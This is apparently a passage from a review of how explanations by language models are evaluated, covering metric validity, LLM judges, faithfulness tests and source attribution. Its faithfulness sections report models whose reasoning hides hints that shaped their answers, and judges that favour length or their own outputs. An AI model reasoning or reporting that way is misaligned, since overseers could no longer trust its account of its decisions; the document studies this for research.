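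Most of the correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5, though Joint-F1 correlated moderately with consistency. Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of items in two rankings. It is 1 if all the pairs agree, −1 if they all disagree, and 0.5 if about three-quarters agree.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that rise and fall together. It produced four groups:

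- the automatic answer scores, with people's ratings of correctness
- the automatic explanation scores, with joint-F1
- the ratings of consistency, usability and utility, with completion time, LocA, joint precision and joint recall
- two measures of the explanation's length

Automatic answer scores therefore seem a reasonable substitute for asking people whether an answer is right. No explanation score was grouped with a corresponding human rating, and joint-F1, which determines the ranking, was not grouped with any human rating.

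The evidence that joint-F1 measures something separate from people's opinions is weaker than the evidence that it is an imprecise guide to them. Joint-F1 was in a different group from the human ratings, but it is calculated from joint precision and joint recall, which were both in the same group as the ratings. Its association with its own group was only 0.55, so it could also have a substantial association with another. The number of groups was also uncertain, since only four of 14 statistical criteria supported four groups, although no other number had more support.

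Noise in the ratings probably lowered the correlations too. Agreement between workers was only 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. Nine of the ten real systems had average utility ratings between 5.6 and 6.3, which left little variation for any score to predict. Schuff and colleagues say they wanted to record subjective opinions, not collect clean labels. That is a fair aim, but the averages might change with another five workers, so no score could predict them closely.

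### Goodhart's law or too few systems

Schuff and colleagues also tracked the correlation between joint-F1 and the human ratings over time, grouping systems by submission date into overlapping 12-month windows. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low and even negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. Early systems with high joint-F1 may have had better explanations, whereas later developers may have found ways to raise the score that didn't help readers.

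*Compiled Memory* (2026), which still uses joint-F1 as its main measure on HotpotQA, describes a system that improved its own instructions using lessons from earlier attempts. At first the lessons were only about finding answers, and the answers got better while the choice of supporting sentences got worse. The developers had to include both answers and supporting sentences in the target.

Ten real systems are too few to show that it happened on the leaderboard. The submissions covered about three years, so an average window would contain three or four of them. Three systems make only three pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by two-thirds. Because the windows overlap, neighbouring results share systems, which can make a chance fall look like a steady trend.

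Another possible cause is that the later windows contained mostly high-scoring systems. The four real systems with the highest joint-F1 all scored between 0.72 and 0.77, while the lowest scored 0.45. In windows made up mostly of high scorers, the differences would have been small enough for noise to determine the systems' order, even if joint-F1 was as valid as before. Schuff and colleagues could have checked this by tracking LocA over the same windows, since developers were not competing on it.

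### Other kinds of explanation

Other studies also support the finding that proxy scores are imprecise. Kayser and colleagues had people judge 3,566 machine explanations of answers about pictures, and compared the judgements with ten automatic scores. The best score, BERTScore, had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with the judgements across the three datasets combined. (Spearman's measure compares rankings, as Kendall's τ does, but usually gives somewhat higher values.) The best correlation was 0.44 on a dataset where many explanations were simple and predictable, but only 0.14 on one of film scenes, where explanations were more speculative and people could give many different ones.

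Despite these results, Kayser and colleagues chose their models' settings using a combination of automatic scores, because asking people each time would have cost too much. Automatic scores can therefore influence a system before anyone tests it with readers.

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) studied human-written explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how events affect one another's probability. One network shows how a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations for clarity and informativeness. According to Schuff and colleagues, the best of 11 automatic scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the ratings, while the two human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

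0.82 is not a fair target for an automatic score, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who liked an explanation probably rated it highly twice. Agreement between different people was only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even after Clinciu and colleagues had removed the explanations that divided opinion most. The study also measured how well the scores rank human writing, which may differ from how well they detect a machine's mistakes.

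The correlations are sometimes higher. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), a paper on implicit hate speech, BLEURT reached 0.50 for informativeness and 0.41 for clarity. A metric with correlations of this size might detect a large improvement across many explanations, but it would be a poor way to choose between two explanations of the same post.

### Several scores instead of one ranking

Schuff and colleagues recommend checking proxy scores against people before relying on them. A new leaderboard has too few systems for this, so they accept a grace period before the first check, then recommend regular checks as the systems change. The result of each check applies only to the kind of reader who took part, since a score that works for school students may not work for researchers.

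They also want regular human evaluation that combines ratings, measures of behaviour such as time and accuracy, and written comments. One worker in their study noted that the system had answered and explained only one of the two players in a question. None of the scores specifically measured that fault, and the comment suggested a new score that would.

Third, they recommend reporting several scores without averaging them. To rank systems without an average, they use Pareto fronts. A system belongs to the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Removing the first front and repeating the procedure gives the second, and so on. This avoids having to decide, for example, how many seconds of reading time a point of usability is worth.

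The method separates systems poorly in their own data. On six human measures, eight of the 15 systems came joint first, including the one that gave random answers with correct sentences, because no other system was both as quick and as easy to judge. Nobody would choose that system, so a leaderboard of this kind needs to apply minimum standards, such as a required level of accuracy, before it ranks systems. Separate scores are still worth publishing, because readers can apply their own standards.

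### Language models as judges

A language model can rate an explanation without comparing it with a human one, which avoids penalising valid reasons that the human reference leaves out. Early results were promising. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) reports Spearman correlations with human ratings between 0.50 and 0.85 on three datasets. ChatGPT did better on informativeness than on clarity, did worst on hate speech, and tended to give lower ratings than people. Its lowest correlation was about the same as BLEURT's best in *Chain of Explanation*, so the advantage over older scores may depend on the task.

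Later studies also found substantial agreement. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, hid the citations in fact-checking explanations and asked people and language models to recover them. The models' results correlated with people's. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had a model rate explanations on eight qualities while playing a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, but the explanations were for predictions from tabular data, not text.

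In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ratings by GPT-4o, a Mistral model and people of explanations of how a classifier identifies iris flowers. They concluded that the models could give useful subjective ratings but were not ready to replace human judges. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues likewise don't treat their model's ratings as a direct substitute for human ones.

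One of the eight qualities in *XAI-Arena* is faithfulness. The judge receives the explanation, the prediction, some input values and a description of the task, but it can't observe how the classifier used those values. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness therefore also applies to this judge. A high rating means the explanation looks faithful to the judge, which is closer to plausibility.

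Some judges also have a length bias, which matters when they score explanations. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers in which one had been padded with extra text. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama 3.3 scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. These are not the newest models, but their scores differ enough that the choice of judge can decide the result. A judge that strongly prefers length might favour ECQA's long explanations over CoS-E's short ones even if their content were not also better.

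*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging pictures and text preferred wordier answers and tended to give their own outputs higher scores. In *Judging the Judges*, model judges didn't consistently prefer outputs from their own model family. Until researchers know when self-preference occurs, it seems unwise to let a model grade its own explanations.

Using several language models as judges, a common precaution, doesn't remove a bias that they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how language models and people rated samples of models' behaviour. The judges' ratings tended to match what the models had reported about themselves, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. The judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.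 Several judges could agree closely on such a rating and still differ from human readers.

How closely language-model judges agree with people also depends on the quality being judged. *Play Favorites* (2025) found closer agreement on qualities where people agreed more with one another. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used two people and two language models to assess explanations of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Agreement between the people and the models was only 0.48 on whether an explainer's plan for testing its explanation was sound, and the people also agreed less with one another on this quality. The researchers therefore left it out of their official scores.

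### Training a scorer for explanations

Some researchers train or design scorers specifically for explanations. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect claims that a document doesn't support and to explain its verdicts. They rewarded an explanation if it led a weaker model to the correct verdict. This method needs no human explanations, but an explanation could earn the reward by stating the verdict without giving a reason.

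In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank five explanations of each sentence pair by quality. When they trained a model to predict a quality score for each explanation separately, the scores were almost identical. In one example, a human explanation got 0.51 and a nonsensical sentence about penguins got 0.48. Training on the order of the whole set changed these scores to 0.91 and 0.13, and several models ranked the test sets perfectly.

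The test was easy, however, because a model could do well by recognising templates. The best explanation in each set came from e-SNLI, and the other four came from fixed templates whose order the researchers had chosen in advance. A harder test would use the mistakes people made in e-SNLI, such as the claim that spectators imply a bike competition, but the training data put every e-SNLI explanation in the top category.

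## Testing whether a model's own account of its answer is true

Even a scorer that ranked explanations exactly as people do would not show whether they accurately describe how the model reached its answer. With highlights, researchers can at least delete the marked words and see whether the answer changes. They often can't do this with a self-explanation, because it may not repeat words from the input. For example, "The film is both fun and instructive" explains the positive label of the earlier review without using the review's words "entertainment" or "education". Self-explanations are also fluent whether or not they are accurate, and the model generates them by the same process as its answers.

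In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that such tests address. The first is whether an explanation reflects what influenced the answer, and the second, for reasoning written before the answer, is whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Reasoning can determine an answer without mentioning a hint that shaped the reasoning.

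### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word into a model's input. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation of the new answer mentions the inserted word.

In one of their e-SNLI examples, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair neutral and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model changed its label to contradiction, which is sensible because the suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", ignored the colour.

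Atanasova and colleagues tested several versions of T5, an older language model, trained to explain its answers. They inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or text from a second model trained to change the label. On e-SNLI, the version with the most failures changed its label for 67% of the sentence pairs. The explanation left out the inserted word in 55% of those cases, so 37% of all pairs had an explanation that was unfaithful by this test. The highest such rates on the other datasets were 59% for CoS-E and 52% for ComVE, in which a model picks the sentence that contradicts common sense.

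These percentages depend partly on how many insertions the researchers tried, because each insertion is another chance to change the answer. Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 16 insertions per text with each method. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the same test with 20 GPT-written insertions per text, so its failure rates are not directly comparable.

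The test detects when an explanation omits a word that mattered, but not when it cites a word that made no difference, so an explanation that copied the whole input would always pass. The inserted word may also have changed the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on other words. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check. They did check whether explanations paraphrased the inserted word, since an automatic search for "blue" would miss "the colours don't match", and found no paraphrases in 800 cases.

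They also proposed a test that turns the explanation into a new input. A model labelled one pair neutral with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it answered that the second follows from the first, so its stated reason did not lead to its original answer. The test needs explanations with a predictable form. The researchers could build new inputs for only 39–45% of the pairs in e-SNLI and couldn't build any for CoS-E.

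### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced a similar test in 2023, using hints that a model should not rely on. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate it by asking whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model works out that the answer is 6. When the user suggests 3, the model writes that 3! is 3 and chooses that answer, without mentioning the suggestion. Turpin and colleagues also used less obvious hints, such as giving the model sample questions whose correct answer was always A.

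Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that proprietary models acknowledged the hints at low rates. *Lie to Me* tested models that anyone can download and found that the rate differed by 50 percentage points between models. The rate also varied by type of hint, with models acknowledging two kinds of rule-breaking hint in 79.4% and 77.7% of cases and hints in metadata in 69.9%.

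Tests that use artificial hints may overstate how faithfully reasoning models explain their answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged cues, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* itself looked for biases that models already had, and found no meaningful difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one built from the same base model. Models may be less able to identify and report a preference picked up in training than a remark about a professor.

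An explanation that doesn't mention a hint isn't always false. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model can't be expected to report a feature it doesn't recognise. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though any short account leaves things out. When they allowed models more computation for reasoning, the models mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that hints could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention them. This supports treating the reasoning as a partial account, but a user who needs to know about an unmentioned hint still doesn't learn of it.

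Mentioning a hint doesn't show that a model's account of its answer is true either. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measures how often the reasoning records a decision to follow a cue, and notes that this measure doesn't test whether the reasoning produced the answer.

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. If a hint no longer changes a model's answers, researchers have no cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a vanishing signal. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no workable dedicated tests of whether reasoning was faithful.

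### Damaging the written reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Parcalabescu and Frank describe four ways of doing this, proposed by Lanham and colleagues in 2023: cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with dots, adding a mistake, or rewording its beginning. For the question about 3!, the mistake might be "1 × 2 × 3 = 8". If the model still answers 6, its answer didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Rewording is the exception because it keeps the meaning the same, so a changed answer counts against the model.

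These tests assume that the model needs the reasoning to reach its answer. A model that can get 3! = 6 without the reasoning can ignore the mistake, and the tests can't show whether its original reasoning accurately described how it got the answer.

Even if a model's answer depends strongly on its written reasoning, that reasoning may not describe how the model reached the answer. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) gave models reasoning written by other models, with any statement of the final answer removed. On 100 medical calculations, agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to 66%, though some of the answers they agreed on were wrong. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own reasoning but 24% with that of a much smaller model, so its answers changed in response to text that a different network had produced. Pal and colleagues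 therefore treat this influence as separate from faithfulness.

### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, tests whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input words, without changing the input. It uses SHAP, which scores each input word by its average effect on the output.

1. Calculate each input word's score for the answer, then divide it by the total size of all the scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. This gives the word's share, *a*.
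2. Do the same for every word the model generates in its explanation, and average the results to get a second share, *e*, for each input word.
3. Compare the two sets of shares:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

CC-SHAP is 1 if the words' shares in the answer and the explanation match exactly, and −1 if they are exact opposites. If "rare", "entertainment" and "education" have shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in the answer and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If their shares in the explanation are instead 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 0.64.

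This gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, and the score varied little when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the test. But the test takes about four minutes per example and doesn't account for the explanation's meaning. If a model wrote that "entertainment" had not affected its decision, generating that sentence would depend heavily on the word "entertainment", so a false explanation could score well.

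Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, because a network could use separate parts to answer and to explain and still produce outputs that agree. In their view, judging faithfulness requires examining the inside of the model, and even then it is unclear how much the two processes would have to share.

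To test whether a model's account of its answer is true, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies concepts that are active inside the network both when the model answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning. It then subtracts those concepts from the calculation of the direct answer and measures how far the answer's probability falls. A large fall is evidence that the answer depends on something the reasoning also involves. But some concepts would probably be active in any discussion of the question, so misleading reasoning might share them too.

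### Predicting answers to altered questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an explanation lets people predict the model's other answers. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model does give that answer, the explanation describes the model accurately, even though not all birds can fly.

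GPT-4 gave a coherent explanation that was inconsistent with its answer to a related question. When the researchers asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. But when they asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions that each explanation might help to answer. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the answers of the model that gave the explanation. A second measure, generality, is higher when an explanation covers more varied questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" covers more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

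On yes/no questions requiring several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise overall than explanations written afterwards. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about 0.02), though different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.38 with one another. Training models to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more informative about the model.

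A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanation, which Chen and colleagues did not measure. The test also misses anything the explanation doesn't address. If a model favours whichever answer comes first, an explanation about pork would not prompt anyone to ask a question that reveals this.

### How far the tests agree

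Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. For one Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% on the hint test to 65% on the inserted-word test.

The results for GPT-2, an older and weaker model, show how such differences can arise. On e-SNLI, it passed the hint test every time, but failed every time the researchers cut its reasoning short, replaced it with dots or added mistakes. Its answers stayed the same despite the changes, which counts as a success in the hint test and a failure in the other three.

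*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compared two newer metrics on explanations by four models. One metric averages three checks:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model writes about it
- whether the model's prediction changes when the explanation is rewritten to support another label
- whether the model notices that it lacks information once important words are missing from the input

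The other metric involves editing the explanation to support a different label and giving it to the model in a new session. If the model switches to that label, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that tends to follow whatever explanation it is given would score well on this metric whether or not its own explanations were true.

The two metrics disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in about 48% of cases on ECQA, on average, and in about half of all cases across datasets. These figures depend on the cutoff the researchers chose for the first metric, which gives a graded score. They counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. With that cutoff, the metrics would disagree about 48% of the time if they were unrelated and the second classed 47% of explanations as faithful. They would also disagree 48% of the time if the second classed 73% as faithful,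 including every explanation in the top quarter, even though they would then rank the explanations compatibly.

The disagreement still has practical consequences. The researchers used each metric to choose sample explanations meant to help models solve school mathematics problems. For a small Mistral model, choosing by the first metric lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points compared with choosing at random, and choosing by the second lowered it by about 40.

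### Checking the tests with edited models

When tests disagree, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava's earlier paper, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, creates such cases by changing which claims a model treats as true.

Suppose one edited version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both should answer no to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the Berlin version and unfaithful to the London version. A metric's diagnosticity is again the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score, and random scores would give 0.50. In the main experiments, the researchers edited models by putting the false facts in the prompt and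 wrote the explanations to match.

The table gives the results for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP appears here as applied to explanations written after the answer.

| Test | Fact-checking: Qwen / Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen / Gemma | Multi-step questions: Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the reasoning | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
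| Cutting it short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Inserting a word | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

No test was reliably better than chance across all the tasks and models. Rewording was the most consistent, but its advantage was small. Replacing the reasoning with dots was the best test for Qwen on fact-checking, but for Gemma on the same task it usually ranked the unfaithful explanation above the faithful one. On multi-step questions, which are closest to the problems people use written reasoning for, no result was significantly above 0.50.

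The inserted-word test's scores of zero are less bad than they look, because the test can only pass or fail an explanation and gets no credit when both explanations in a pair get the same result. A zero therefore means that the test never rated the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, not that it rated the unfaithful one higher. Whether scoring is pass-or-fail or graded also explains much of the performance of the other tests. On fact-checking with Qwen, the test that replaces reasoning with dots scored only 0.01 as a pass-or-fail test but 0.82 when it measured the change in the answer's probability, which is a good reason to prefer graded measures.

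The procedure depends on the edits working. To check them, the researchers compared how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, assuming that the faithful one should be more predictable. It nearly always was for fact-checking. On a fourth task, which uses analogies between cities and countries, the faithful explanation was more predictable less than half the time, perhaps because the edits contradicted very familiar facts. The table leaves that task out because the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful. Sun has since proposed another framework, FaithMATE, for checking tests of written reasoning.

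### Do these tests suit large language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that most existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations because large language models violate the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified as underlying these tests.

Large models may give different answers to the same input. If a model calls a sentence pair neutral in 70% of runs and a contradiction in the other 30%, two runs would give different labels 42% of the time. A researcher who ran the model once before inserting "blue" and once after could easily mistake a random change for an effect of the word. The model's explanation may also vary between runs.

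Small changes of wording can also alter the answer, and removing a comma or adding "Please answer this question" may be enough. So when inserting a word changes the answer, the cause may be the model's general sensitivity to wording rather than the word's meaning.

Finally, a model may answer from memory when researchers remove the relevant parts of the input, such as the information needed to answer a question. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that artificial inputs can contain patterns that models exploit, which would let a model pass the test for the wrong reason.

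Researchers can account for varying answers by running the original text many times and counting only changes that exceed the normal variation. Cheah and colleagues instead remove the random element from the model's choice of words, although their results then describe only that setting. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how much the variation matters using a hypothetical predictor that always knew each model's most likely answer. Its results suggest that random variation explains only about a third of the shortfall from perfect prediction for one Qwen model and a seventh for one Gemma model.

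A model's sensitivity to wording is a weaker excuse for an incomplete explanation than it seems. If a comma changed the answer, the comma was part of the cause, and an explanation that gives only sensible-sounding reasons leaves something out. Sensitivity to wording is a stronger objection to tests that expect similar inputs to have similar explanations. The objection about memory mainly affects tests that remove words, not those that plant hints or alter questions.

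### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

Herrewijnen and colleagues explicitly set simulatability aside, but the strongest reply to their case relies on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical example, the model reads a patient's age, symptoms and test results, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. Another language model then predicts the first model's decision about a second patient who differs in no more than two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Most of the 7,000 pairs come from real records, which avoids the strange texts that deleting words can produce.

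The measure is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions were 80% accurate without explanations and 86% with them, this normalised simulatability gain would be 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which also used people as predictors, reached a positive conclusion too.

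Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a different model. To check this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, which is evidence that they contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so most of the benefit didn't require self-knowledge.

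Some explanations were also seriously misleading, which the averages don't show. In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The gain was only 6% on such moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on predicting diabetes.

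These results counter the claim that nobody can usefully test self-explanations. However, the experiments involved choices between two answers, and the models had no obvious reason to conceal anything. Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by their actionability, but they accept that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe, so their proposal still needs tests like these.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

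If a test can detect unfaithful explanations, developers can also use it to train models. Turpin and colleagues developed one training method in 2025, in which a language model rewrites ordinary reasoning so that it gives the answer a hint suggests and states why the hint influenced it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reproduces the instructions for this method. Training on the rewritten text gives a model examples of how to acknowledge a hint. But because another model made up these acknowledgments, the trained model might learn to cite hints that had no effect on its answer.

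Cheah and colleagues reward a model for explanations that match its own behaviour. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert "secretly" before "stayed late". If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, it earns the reward only if its explanation mentions "secretly". If the answer doesn't change, it earns the reward only if the explanation leaves the word out. A model could do well on the original inserted-word test by mentioning every insertion, but here it would lose the reward whenever the insertion didn't change its answer.

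Cheah and colleagues calculated the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. For two models, each with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. It reached 0.69 on datasets not seen in training. The researchers also checked whether the models were exploiting the reward, for example by copying large parts of the question, and concluded that they were not.

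Cheah and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of training, in which models learned to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this, but their explanations still tended to leave out the influential words. A model can apparently have information about its own behaviour without using it when it explains its answers.

The improvement carried over to new datasets much better than to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, the Llama model became somewhat better at reporting the influence of a user's stated opinion, but the Qwen model did not. Training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. The models seem to have learned mainly to report the kind of insertion they were trained on. Developers who want explanations to reveal biases acquired in training would need to test for those biases directly, because such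 biases don't come from an inserted word.

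## Explaining generated text instead of a single label

Most of the tests described so far concern why a model chose one label from a short list. Language models also write summaries, translations and long answers, and the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted tools that could explain these too. A classifier makes one decision about a film review, so there is one probability to explain. A text generator calculates a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of words and parts of words, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each choice depends on the user's input and on everything the model has already written.

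### Three ways to explain one sentence

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Choosing the next word is a classification with a very long list of labels, so existing methods can explain it. But they usually give the highest score to the word just before, here "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well.

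A contrastive explanation instead addresses why the model chose "barking" rather than a particular alternative, called the foil. One version erases each input word in turn and compares the effects on the two candidates. If *q* is the model's score for a candidate, *x* the input, and *x*₋ᵢ the input without word *i*, the contrastive score of word *i* is

$$[q(\text{barking} \mid x) - q(\text{barking} \mid x_{-i})] - [q(\text{crying} \mid x) - q(\text{crying} \mid x_{-i})]$$

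Suppose erasing "from" lowers both candidates' scores by 4. The contrastive score of "from" is then zero, because it favours neither candidate. If erasing "dog" lowers the score of "barking" by 3 and that of "crying" by 1, "dog" has a contrastive score of 2. These numbers are invented, but Yin and Neubig found that "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

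They also tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict GPT-2's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning each saw 400 texts with two easily confused candidates for the next word. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% or 64.0% with ordinary explanations, and 64.6% or 65.6% with contrastive ones, depending on the method. Making the explanations contrastive therefore added only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students were right only 52% of the time even with contrastive explanations, which is close to guessing.

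The user also has to choose a foil from thousands of possible words. Yin and Neubig found that similar evidence explains why the model preferred its word to many different foils. When the model's word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. A few representative foils might therefore cover most of what a user wants to know about one word, but not about a paragraph, which has far more alternatives.

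The third option is to explain the probability of a whole passage. If GPT-2 continued with "barking at night" and gave the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the passage's probability would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) does to extend its word scores to longer passages. Explaining the whole passage at once loses detail, since "dog" may matter for "barking" but not for "night". It is better suited to tracing where a claim in a long answer came from.

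### Tracing a passage to its sources with ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains a generated passage by scoring the sentences in the documents the model received. The aim is to find the sentences that caused the model to write the passage, which the paper calls contributive attribution. Ordinary citations are corroborative, meaning they point to text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the documents may support the claim, but a contributive method should still find the misread sentence.

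ContextCite has four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Make shortened copies of the documents, in which each sentence has a 50% chance of staying.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the original passage, and convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts these values from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

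ContextCite is close to LIME, but it uses sentences instead of words and treats every copy as equally important. It fits the weights with LASSO, which assumes that only a few sentences matter and sets most weights to zero, so it needs few copies. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences, and ContextCite found the two that were mainly responsible using only 32 shortened copies. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 copies to determine the 98 weights and a constant.

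Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the one, three or five top-ranked sentences and measuring how far the logarithm of the passage's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of removing random sets of sentences. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Attention-based scores came close for a Llama model but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

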